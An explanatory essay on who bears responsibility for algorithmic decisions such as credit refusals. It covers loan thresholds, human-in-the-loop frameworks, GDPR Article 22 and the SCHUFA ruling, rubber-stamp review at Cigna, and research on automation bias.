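# Who is responsible when an algorithm decides: full automation, decision support and social media feed ranking

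## Predictions, decisions and the kinds of responsibility

Banks, employers, welfare offices and websites use algorithms to make decisions about people. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from credit applications, college admission, help for job seekers, refugee settlement and child welfare. An algorithmic decision is an outcome for a person or case that a computed score or rule wholly or partly determines. In a fully automated decision, the outcome takes effect without anyone considering the individual case, as when a social media site orders the posts in a user's feed. In decision support, the algorithm only provides a recommendation to a person, who has the authority to decide otherwise.

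When a decision made by or with an algorithm does harm, several parties may have to answer for it: the developer who built the system, the deployer (the organisation that uses it), an employee who followed its advice or supervised it, and users who had some part in the result. How responsibility is divided among them depends on what each of them chose and on what "responsible" means.

### From a score to a refusal

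A bank, for example, might use a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default. That estimate is a prediction, and it doesn't determine whether to lend. The bank also needs a decision rule, which specifies what to do at each probability. The action, paying out the money or sending the refusal, is a further step.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1,000 and a default costs it 8,000. If *p* is the probability of default, the bank expects to gain 1,000 × (1 − *p*) and lose 8,000 × *p*. The expected gain is larger than the expected loss when *p* is below 1,000 / (1,000 + 8,000), which is 1/9, or about 11.1%. So the bank turns down an applicant with a 15% probability of default. If the score is accurate, lending to a hundred such applicants would earn 85,000 from repaid loans and lose 120,000 to defaults.

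If the bank instead puts the loss at 4,000, the cut-off rises to 1,000 / 5,000, or 20%. The same hundred applicants still bring in 85,000 but now cost only 60,000. The applicant at 15% gets her loan, although neither she nor the model has changed.

A figure like 8,000 comes partly from the bank's accounts, which show how much money it failed to recover on past defaults. But somebody also has to decide what belongs in the sum, which might include staff time spent chasing debts and the damage that a default does to the borrower's own life. The value of a loan that is repaid also depends on what the bank chooses to count. If the bank decides that lending to a sound borrower is worth a further 500 to the town it serves, the cut-off moves to 1,500 / 9,500, about 15.8%, and the applicant at 15% is accepted again. The threshold therefore reflects a human value judgement, even if the person who typed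 it in thought of it as a technical setting. The bank's sums also leave out the harm to people who are refused but would have repaid, who make up 85 of every hundred applicants refused at 15%.

Tschiatschek and colleagues state the same idea in general form. An organisation chooses the available algorithm that maximises an objective plus a weighted sum of social statistics, such as the change in unemployment among women. The weights express how much the organisation cares about each statistic, and they play the same role as the 8,000 at the bank.

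People make choices at several points besides the threshold. Before it is set, someone chooses the objective, which could be to predict default, profit, or which borrowers could manage the repayments without hardship. Someone also chooses the data, and a bank's own records show repayment only for people it has lent to. Whoever chooses the model decides how much accuracy to give up for a formula that staff can follow. Once the threshold is set, a manager decides where to use the model, and may apply one built for car loans to small businesses. The bank also decides which cases, if any, a person will review, whether refused applicants can appeal, and whether the person hearing an appeal can change the result. A developer typically makes the early choices and a deployer the later ones, though a bank that builds its own model makes them all. Most of these choices govern thousands of applications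 at once, and people look at individual applications only in a review or an appeal.

### The same score with and without a loan officer

With the cut-off at 11.1%, the bank's system can automatically send the applicant at 15% a refusal within seconds, without anyone opening the file. Alternatively, it can show a loan officer the 15% and a recommendation to refuse. The officer can override the recommendation and approve the loan. She may know something missing from the data, such as that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, or she may be acting on a prejudice. Tschiatschek and colleagues allow for both possibilities in their account of the person who makes the final decision.

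Either way, the officer has power over the bank's valuation as well as over the case. An officer who approves everyone up to 20% has in effect halved the loss figure, although nobody at the bank decided to halve it. Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that when reviewers face no constraints, whoever chose the algorithm has no control over the values that the whole process puts into effect. They also prove that even when reviewers may change only a small share of the recommendations, an organisation can pick the wrong algorithm if it ignores what its reviewers will do. They used a standard machine-learning dataset to show that a few changes can matter a great deal, so it remains unclear how often real officers depart from advice. If the officer sees only "refuse", she cannot tell whether the bank counted the loss at 8,000 or at 4,000, or which overrides it would welcome.

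Engineers describe such arrangements by the human's place relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the system runs. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) set out the usual terms in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. A human in the loop takes an active part in the process, like the officer who must approve or refuse each application. A human on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary, like a manager who watches automatic refusals and can halt them. When humans are out of the loop, the system operates without their direct intervention. The supervisor's position has worried people for decades. *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter from the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, described a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

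Chiodo and colleagues think that "in the loop" covers too many different arrangements, and they sort these by whether a human answer can change the result. They treat the human as the outside source in an oracle machine, a program from the theory of computation that can pause, ask such a source a question and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different possible outputs. In trivial monitoring there are no real questions, and the person can only let the program run or stop it, like a loan officer who may hold back a refusal letter but cannot alter it. In endpoint action there is exactly one real question, at the end, and the answer is the output, as when the officer picks "approve" or "refuse" on a screen. Involved interaction has more than one, with no fixed limit, as when she works through the amount, the term and the security, running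 the program again after each change.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because the person learns something about what the program is doing from every real question. They concede that after a long exchange it is hard to say whose contribution led to the refusal, whereas a single approval at the end can be attributed to one person. They call this trade-off between explanation and attribution unavoidable, which may be too strong for something as simple as a credit score. The bank could keep a log and rerun the program with one answer changed, although it still could not find out what the officer would have typed next.

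There are also degrees between deciding and advising, which engineers were grading by the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and examined how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. The ten-level scale that goes back to their work runs from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone and disregards the human. In between, the computer may offer a set of options or suggest one of them. Higher up, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and higher still it does so unless the human vetoes it within a set time. If the loan officer is at lunch, a system that needs approval keeps the applicant waiting, while one that only allows a veto sends the refusal when the time runs out.

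A single scale works poorly for a system that automates one part of a job completely and another part hardly at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The bank's system might fetch the credit record and compute the 15% unaided, leave the choice to the officer, and then send the letter by itself. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An officer who used to read whole files and now sees a score has a different job, even if her formal authority hasn't changed. The law still has to draw a line among these degrees of automation,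 and European data protection law draws one at decisions "based solely on automated processing".

### What "responsible" can mean

Who is responsible for the refusal depends on what "responsible" means. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of the word, using a story reprinted in Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. A sea captain got drunk every night and lost his ship with all aboard. He was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job (role responsibility). He was responsible for the loss because his drinking caused it (causal responsibility), though he blamed the winter storms. The doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that they judged him sane (capacity responsibility). The courts found him legally responsible, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths (both liability responsibility).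 For algorithmic decisions, it helps to distinguish five ideas.

A person or thing has causal responsibility for an outcome if it helped cause that outcome. The score of 15%, the cut-off of 11.1% and the officer's click, if there was one, all helped cause the refusal.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. For example, the bank's head of credit risk has to check that about 15% of applicants with a score of 15% actually default.

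According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person is morally responsible for an action if she stands in the right relation to it for others to hold her accountable. If the head of credit risk knew that the model overstated the risk of lending to recent immigrants and left it running, she deserves blame for the refusals that followed. Causing harm is not enough for moral responsibility. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has caused it, but she may not be to blame.

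Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision, whether or not one is to blame for it. The bank may owe the applicant an account of why a 15% risk led to a refusal even if the refusal was entirely proper. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that Hart gave answerability the wrong place. For Gardner, the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to give reasons for what one did, as a justification or an excuse, and the importance of blame and punishment ultimately depends on that ability. He contrasts giving reasons with explanations that treat a person as an object, such as that the wind blew her sideways. A printout of the variables that raised a score to 15% is closer to the second kind of explanation, and somebody at the bank still has to say why 15% is reason enough to refuse.

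Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment, and it does not always require fault. Under some rules, a court could order the bank to compensate an applicant for an unlawful refusal even if no employee had done anything wrong. Johnson illustrates this strict liability with a company that must pay for the harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

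Separating these senses makes it easier to judge a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces. According to the slide, a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. The premise is true of a credit-scoring program, which can cause a refusal but cannot justify it or compensate anyone for it. But the conclusion follows only if no person answers for what the program does either, and somebody at the bank chose the 8,000 and somebody decided that no officer would look at the file.

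### Control and knowledge

Blame is harder to place than causation or liability. Johnson counts a person as blameworthy when they were able to understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and caused harm by doing it. Philosophers usually require the person to meet two conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have acted with an adequate degree of freedom (the control condition) and been sufficiently aware of what they were doing and what it might lead to (the knowledge condition).

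The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969, against a common view, that a person can be to blame for an action even if she could not have done otherwise. In his example, Jones does something for his own reasons while another man, Black, stands by, ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. Critics question whether Jones really has no alternative. If Frankfurt is right, a loan officer who refuses an applicant because she agrees with the system's advice is not excused by the fact that the system would have blocked an override.

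The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the knowledge condition for responsibility with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, breaking her arm. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. To be blameworthy, he would plausibly have to be aware of what he was doing, why it was wrong, its likely consequences and some alternative, though philosophers dispute each of these requirements. The usual test for consequences is whether he could reasonably have foreseen the harm, even if he didn't.

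Ignorance does not always excuse, however. If John had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would say that he could be to blame for his ignorance, and therefore for the injury. Much the same is true of a risk manager who never opened the report on her model's errors. Some philosophers think such blame is rarer than it looks. They hold that she is culpable for her ignorance only if she was aware of doing wrong when she left the report unopened, and that people seldom are. Their opponents reply that if blame required this awareness, people could escape it by avoiding any thought about whether they were doing wrong.

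At the bank, control and knowledge may belong to different people. The developer knows how often the model errs but has never met the applicant, while the officer has met her but may know nothing about the model. The executives who settled on 8,000 fixed the cut-off for everyone, perhaps without picturing a person at 15%. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) observes that traditional accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences. It is hard to find anyone at the bank who fits that description.

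## When a decision counts as fully automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, set out three conditions for this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and its effects must be legal or similarly significant.

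### The elements of Article 22

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court reads the word broadly. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) counts as a decision any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual, according to its 2024 opinion for the Dutch minister in charge of taxation, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*.

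"Solely" is harder, because a company can always put a person at the end of the process. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' guide for organisations, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), repeats the view of the EU's data protection authorities that a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement"; the involvement has to be more than a token gesture.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal position, as a fine, a permit or a tax bill does. Other effects count only if they are significant, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says depends heavily on the case. Having to send more information about an application is normally not enough, but losing income can be. The authority cites 2023 rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on automated decisions that affected the earnings of Ola and Uber drivers. It also concludes that the effects a type of decision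 could have matter more than its effect on one person, so even a decision in someone's favour can fall under Article 22.

If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the CJEU held that the ban applies without anyone having to complain first. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the outcome. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

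The bank that sends the applicant at 15% a refusal within seconds meets all three conditions. It must therefore show that automation is necessary for the contract or obtain her explicit consent, unless a law authorises the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use by allowing companies to rely on it even if a person could have taken the same decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely" and needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

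### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders scores estimating how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. A woman whom the CJEU calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

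The court did not accept this distinction between a prediction and a decision as a defence. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan. On that finding, the score already had a significant effect on OQ, and no human had taken part in producing it.

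The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because lenders generally don't know how the score was calculated. The ruling makes SCHUFA, which has that information, answerable.

In SCHUFA, the court asked how strongly lenders relied on the score and did not examine what any employee did with a file. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, says the court concluded that bank employees never contested the score and that their intervention was therefore not meaningful, but the judgment contains no such finding. A Dutch parliamentary paper from the Staten-Generaal more accurately says that Article 22 can apply to the score even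 though a human takes the final decision.

The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose a scoring company sells the same 15% score to two banks. One refuses nearly everyone above its cut-off, while officers at the other often lend anyway. The score is a decision at the first bank and probably only advice at the second, so the scoring company's legal duties depend on customers' habits that it may not be able to observe. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

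The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German legislation provides a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their production.

### What explanation the company owes

People subject to these decisions are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how an operator in Austria turned down a customer, CK, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information, and the court responsible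 for enforcing that finding asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* that the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, according to a passage of the ruling quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. A complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company could instead tell a person to what extent different data about them would have changed the result.

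At the bank, the applicant might learn that two more years in her job would have lowered her estimated risk from 15% to 10%, below the cut-off of 11.1%. She could then check whether the bank had recorded her employment correctly. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the Dutch authority takes a similar view, that people need an explanation so they can check the data and challenge the decision. But this kind of explanation covers only the score, not the bank's reasons for its cut-off.

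If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to turn to an authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The company cannot decide this itself, as SCHUFA tried to do with OQ.

### British, Californian and Colorado wording

UK lawmakers have tried to specify how much a human must do. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with a test of "meaningful human involvement". A decision rests solely on automated processing if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can add detail by regulation. The Act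 also loosened the ban. Since February 2026, British organisations have been free to automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on significant decisions. The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The regulator defines substantial replacement as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, so the term is closer to "solely" than it sounds. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A loan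 officer who sees only the word "refuse" and doesn't know what it is based on would struggle to meet the first requirement.

By contrast, Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers AI systems that make a consequential decision, such as one about a loan or a job, or are a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor is something an AI system generates that helps make the decision and can alter its outcome. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to the end of June 2026 while it considered rewriting the law, so this definition was left less settled than the British and Californian ones.

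The definitions give different results when a conscientious loan officer reads the whole file, considers the 15% and refuses the loan. Her decision is not automated under the British and Californian definitions or the GDPR, though under the GDPR the score itself may count as an automated decision if the bank almost always follows it. Colorado's definition covers the system whatever she does, because the score helped her and could have altered the outcome. A company therefore gains nothing under Colorado's definition by adding a reviewer for show. The drawbacks are that a bank has the same duties whether or not its officers do real work, and that almost any score a decision-maker looks at could alter the outcome.

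### A reviewer who approves everything

In 2023, the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on a reviewer problem of this kind at the health insurer Cigna. Cigna used a program called PxDx, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures the company accepted for that diagnosis. When the two did not match, company doctors signed off on refusals in batches. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

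Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple code-matching tool that sped up payments to doctors, and said that because the review took place after treatment, nobody was denied care. Policyholders sued in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go forward. The judge ruled on whether the claims were legally adequate and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

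If the reported figure is right, it is hard to see these refusals as human decisions in any useful sense. The doctors had the authority to approve a claim, but nobody can open a file in 1.2 seconds. The average might hide a few claims that got several minutes, and only those would be human decisions. Cigna's best argument, that a doctor has little to add if a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, is a reason to automate the decision openly. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, Dutch law accepts this reasoning for some public benefits. Officials have almost no discretion over who gets child benefit, for example, so the government may automate those decisions as long as they don't rest on profiling.

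### A score that decides who gets a human look

Sometimes an algorithm only selects which cases a person will examine. The Dutch tax office runs every income tax return through selection rules, one of which might pick out first-time home owners because they often make mistakes. Officials check the selected returns, and the computer turns the rest into tax assessments without anyone examining them.

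The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats selecting a return for a check as a decision based on profiling. It points out that people who are not selected are profiled too, since flagging 1% of returns as risky means labelling the other 99% as low-risk. But being selected usually has no legal effect, and an ordinary check takes only time and effort. A check also makes it more likely that an error will be found, which the authority does not consider significant on its own.

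The answer changes if selection has other consequences. One flag might lead to a full check every year, or the tax office might share it with other agencies that act on it. The authority also regards an unannounced home visit by an official as a fully automated decision if, in practice, only the computer decided on it and the official does not know how the selection rule works.

What happens to people whose cases no human reviews matters at least as much. A taxpayer whose return the rules don't select for review normally receives an assessment that matches it. But suppose an employer's program ranks 500 job applications and a recruiter reads only the top 50. The program alone rejects the other 450 applicants, so the employer would be wrong to describe those decisions as human, even if a recruiter made every job offer.

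### A default that stands unless someone objects

If no rule selects a Dutch tax assessment for checking, it stands unless the taxpayer objects, in which case the tax office has to reconsider it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, still considers the assessment fully automated. In its view, a human has to be involved between the system's choice and the consequences for the person, and an assessment creates a duty to pay straight away. The assessment is lawful because it is based on the taxpayer's own figures and other known facts instead of a prediction about her, and because Dutch administrative law provides enough safeguards, including the right to object.

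The authority also requires that an objection be able to undo the harm of a wrong decision completely. The system must therefore detect when that might be impossible, for example when a surprisingly large bill could force someone to take steps she cannot reverse. It must then stop and give her a chance to respond first.

A bank system that sends each refusal unless a loan officer vetoes it in time also acts by default. A person has considered the case if the officer opens the file and lets the refusal go, but not if the time runs out before she looks. The same procedure therefore produces both kinds of decision, and applicants cannot tell from the letter which kind they received.

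### How to tell whether the reviewer matters

A reviewer needs formal authority to change the outcome in order to make a difference, but that authority is not enough. Checking for it is the simplest test, because the answer is in a job description or procedure manual. Cigna's doctors would pass that test, and so would a manager in an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The manager receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never received instructions on how to change anything in the system.

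A second possibility is to count how often reviewers override the system, but this rate alone does not show whether they review carefully. Suppose the bank's system recommends 1,000 refusals and ten of them are mistakes. An excellent officer who finds all ten has an override rate of 1%. An officer who reverses ten refusals at random has the same rate, although she will probably miss every mistake. An officer who accepts every recommendation has a rate of 0%, but so would the excellent officer if the system made no mistakes. A low rate can therefore mean that the algorithm is good, that the reviewer is inattentive or that she is afraid. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes staff at Polish employment offices who rarely departed from an algorithm's result because the system recorded every change and they feared punishment for errors. A high rate does not prove careful review either, since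 it may come from a bad model or a prejudiced officer. The authority accordingly treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation.

In SCHUFA, the court relied on the fact that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low. It used this fact to decide whether the company behind the score owed duties to OQ, which depends on how much the score influences the bank's decision. The same fact should not be used to judge whether a bank's officers do their job, because careful officers who had an accurate score would also follow it almost always.

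The better test is whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome and would have done so if the case had called for it. Without that last condition, a refusal would count as fully automated even when an officer had studied the file and agreed with it.

Most of the Dutch criteria concern whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome. According to the consultation draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention*, reviewers should be able to consider relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, such as a dentist's appointment that made a warehouse worker clock in late. They also need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, enough time for the decision, and freedom to disagree without being punished for an honest mistake. The design of the screen matters too, because a red risk score can suggest fraud before the reviewer has read anything. The authority issued its final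 guidelines in July 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, summarizes their aim as ensuring that intervention serves a practical purpose and is not merely symbolic.

Whether reviewers would have changed a wrong outcome requires an experiment. The draft suggests that organisations deliberately slip misleading data or wrong outputs into the work and see whether reviewers notice. They can also have reviewers decide some cases before the algorithm gives its answer, or mix people whom it did not flag in with those it did. If the bank plants 50 wrong refusals and an officer catches 45, she is adding something, however low her normal override rate. If she catches two, her authority to override is worth little. (How reviewers tend to perform is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

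This test has weaknesses too. Someone has to know the right answer, which is easy for a misplaced comma but difficult for a borderline loan on which two good officers would disagree. Planted errors may be cruder than real ones. Reviewers who know about the tests may concentrate harder for a while, and according to the draft, monitoring can also make them less willing to question the algorithm. The result describes a reviewer's general performance, so an applicant can't use it to find out whether anybody thought about her file when she was refused. For that she needs records of what the officer saw and how long the officer spent on the file.

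The applicant cannot see such records or plant errors in the bank's system, but the bank can do both. The GDPR also requires an organisation that processes personal data to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's basic principles. Before the bank calls its reviewers' decisions human, it is reasonable to expect it to show that the reviewers catch mistakes.

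## What a human adds when an algorithm advises

Suppose an algorithm answers yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of every 100 right. A person checks its answers and overrides 20 of every 100. If the algorithm was wrong in 8 of those 20 cases, she corrects 8 mistakes and makes 12 new ones, so accuracy falls to 76%. If it was wrong in 14, she corrects 14 mistakes and makes 6, so accuracy rises to 88%.

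If a reviewer overrides *k* cases and the algorithm was wrong in *w* of them, the number of right answers changes by *w* − (*k* − *w*), or 2*w* − *k*. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only when the algorithm is wrong in more than half the cases overridden. This is hard to achieve, because this algorithm is wrong in only a fifth of all cases. Someone who overrode 20 of 100 cases at random would correct about 4 mistakes and introduce 16 new ones, lowering accuracy to 68%. The job also gets harder as algorithms improve. If the algorithm is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who overrides 20 cases in 100 lowers accuracy even if she finds all 5 mistakes. If there are more than two possible answers, she has to do even better, since replacing a wrong answer does not guarantee a right one.

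Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the bank in the earlier sections loses 8,000 on a default and earns only 1,000 on a repaid loan. When a loan officer approves applicants the system would refuse, the bank is better off only if more than 8 in 9 of them repay. When she refuses applicants the system would accept, the bank is better off if more than 1 in 9 of them would have defaulted. If 80% of the applicants she approves against the system's advice repay, she makes the bank's decisions more accurate but loses it money.

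### People, machines and the two together

To test whether people meet this standard, researchers measure how well people perform alone, how well the algorithm performs alone, and how well people perform with its advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference, but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

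The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's alone by 0.54. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they were right 69% of the time. In identifying birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination reached 90%.

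In the hotel task, people introduced more errors than they corrected when they overrode the algorithm. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine. That would be a problem for oversight, because organisations tend to adopt an algorithm when it outperforms their staff. The effect of combining people and algorithms also varied by task, with a loss when people chose among fixed options, as a loan officer does, and a gain, though not a statistically significant one, when they created something such as a text or an image.

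Most of that research used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its 2022–23 studies, which might have meant that the problem was fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore studied only generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35.

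The older finding holds for generative AI in general, but it is less certain for the newest models. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so the averages can include few results from models released in 2026. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average of −0.35 is a poor guide to the effect in any particular bank or court.

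Whether these results count against human review depends on what the human and algorithm together are compared with. If the law or the nature of a decision requires a human, the bank can't use the algorithm alone, so the relevant result is that advice usually helps people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out standards for oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Next is error detection, where the person notices bad outputs and decides whether to override them. The most demanding is that the person and the algorithm together do better than either alone. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary days might still be worth having if the system starts refusing everyone, and an average over ordinary cases would not show that benefit.

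### Too much trust and too little

The reviewer who brought accuracy down to 76% got 24 answers wrong. In 12 cases she accepted the algorithm's wrong advice, and in the other 12 she rejected correct advice. The same person can therefore trust an algorithm both too much and too little.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Green (2022) reviews the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and describes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a loan officer overlooks a forged payslip that the software did not flag. In a commission error, a person follows advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed three times as many matches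 as were correct. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and Green reports that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output.

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova tested whether people catch an algorithm's worst mistakes. In autumn 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from another person. Both gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew they were equally accurate on average. When the students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. That share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust the advice.

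The students' adjustments made the estimates less accurate. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often than those with small errors, and tended to change them by less, which is the opposite of what an emergency brake should do. Students who could make adjustments were nevertheless more confident in their predictions. The option to intervene made the algorithm more popular but its results worse, at least among students who knew nothing about the people beyond a short profile.

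The opposite mistake is to discount advice that is better than one's own judgement. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, describes an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study it covers, Green and Chen (2019) asked participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score itself.

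Green and Chen also found that the score reduced false positives (defendants wrongly expected to reoffend) among both Black and white defendants. But among high-risk defendants, the advice affected the two groups differently. Green cites this as evidence that people can show racial bias in how they use advice. Testing a score for fairness before a court adopts it is therefore not enough, because even a fair score can lead to unequal decisions if people act on it more readily for one group.

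The research gives only a rough idea of when each failing appears. People seem to defer when they have little to compare the advice with, like the students or an officer looking at a blurred face. They seem to resist when they already have an established judgement, as judges do, or when they are pursuing something the algorithm does not measure. Incentives matter too. Staff at the Polish employment offices mentioned earlier feared punishment for errors, so they rarely departed from the algorithm. None of these studies varied all of these conditions together, so this is only a plausible reading of the pattern.

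Explaining the algorithm's output is a popular remedy, but the results are mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found that people improved more with AI when its output was explained. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. These findings may be compatible. If an explanation makes people follow advice more often, it will help where the advice is usually better than their own judgement, but it will also make them accept more wrong advice. Green is more hopeful about asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which gives them something to compare it with.

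### Judges and risk scores

Sentencing in Virginia shows how experienced professionals use an algorithm's advice in real decisions. In 2003 the state introduced a risk score meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) found that judges often overrode its recommendations. Departures towards leniency were associated with a defendant's age, marital status and employment, and Black defendants received longer sentences relative to the algorithm's advice. The score's influence declined over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were developing automation bias.

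Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation to divert people from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The simulation assumes that people whom judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned some of them because of a real danger that the score didn't reflect, reoffending would have risen more. Even if the simulation is right, whether less imprisonment justifies the extra crime is a value judgement, like the bank's 8,000.

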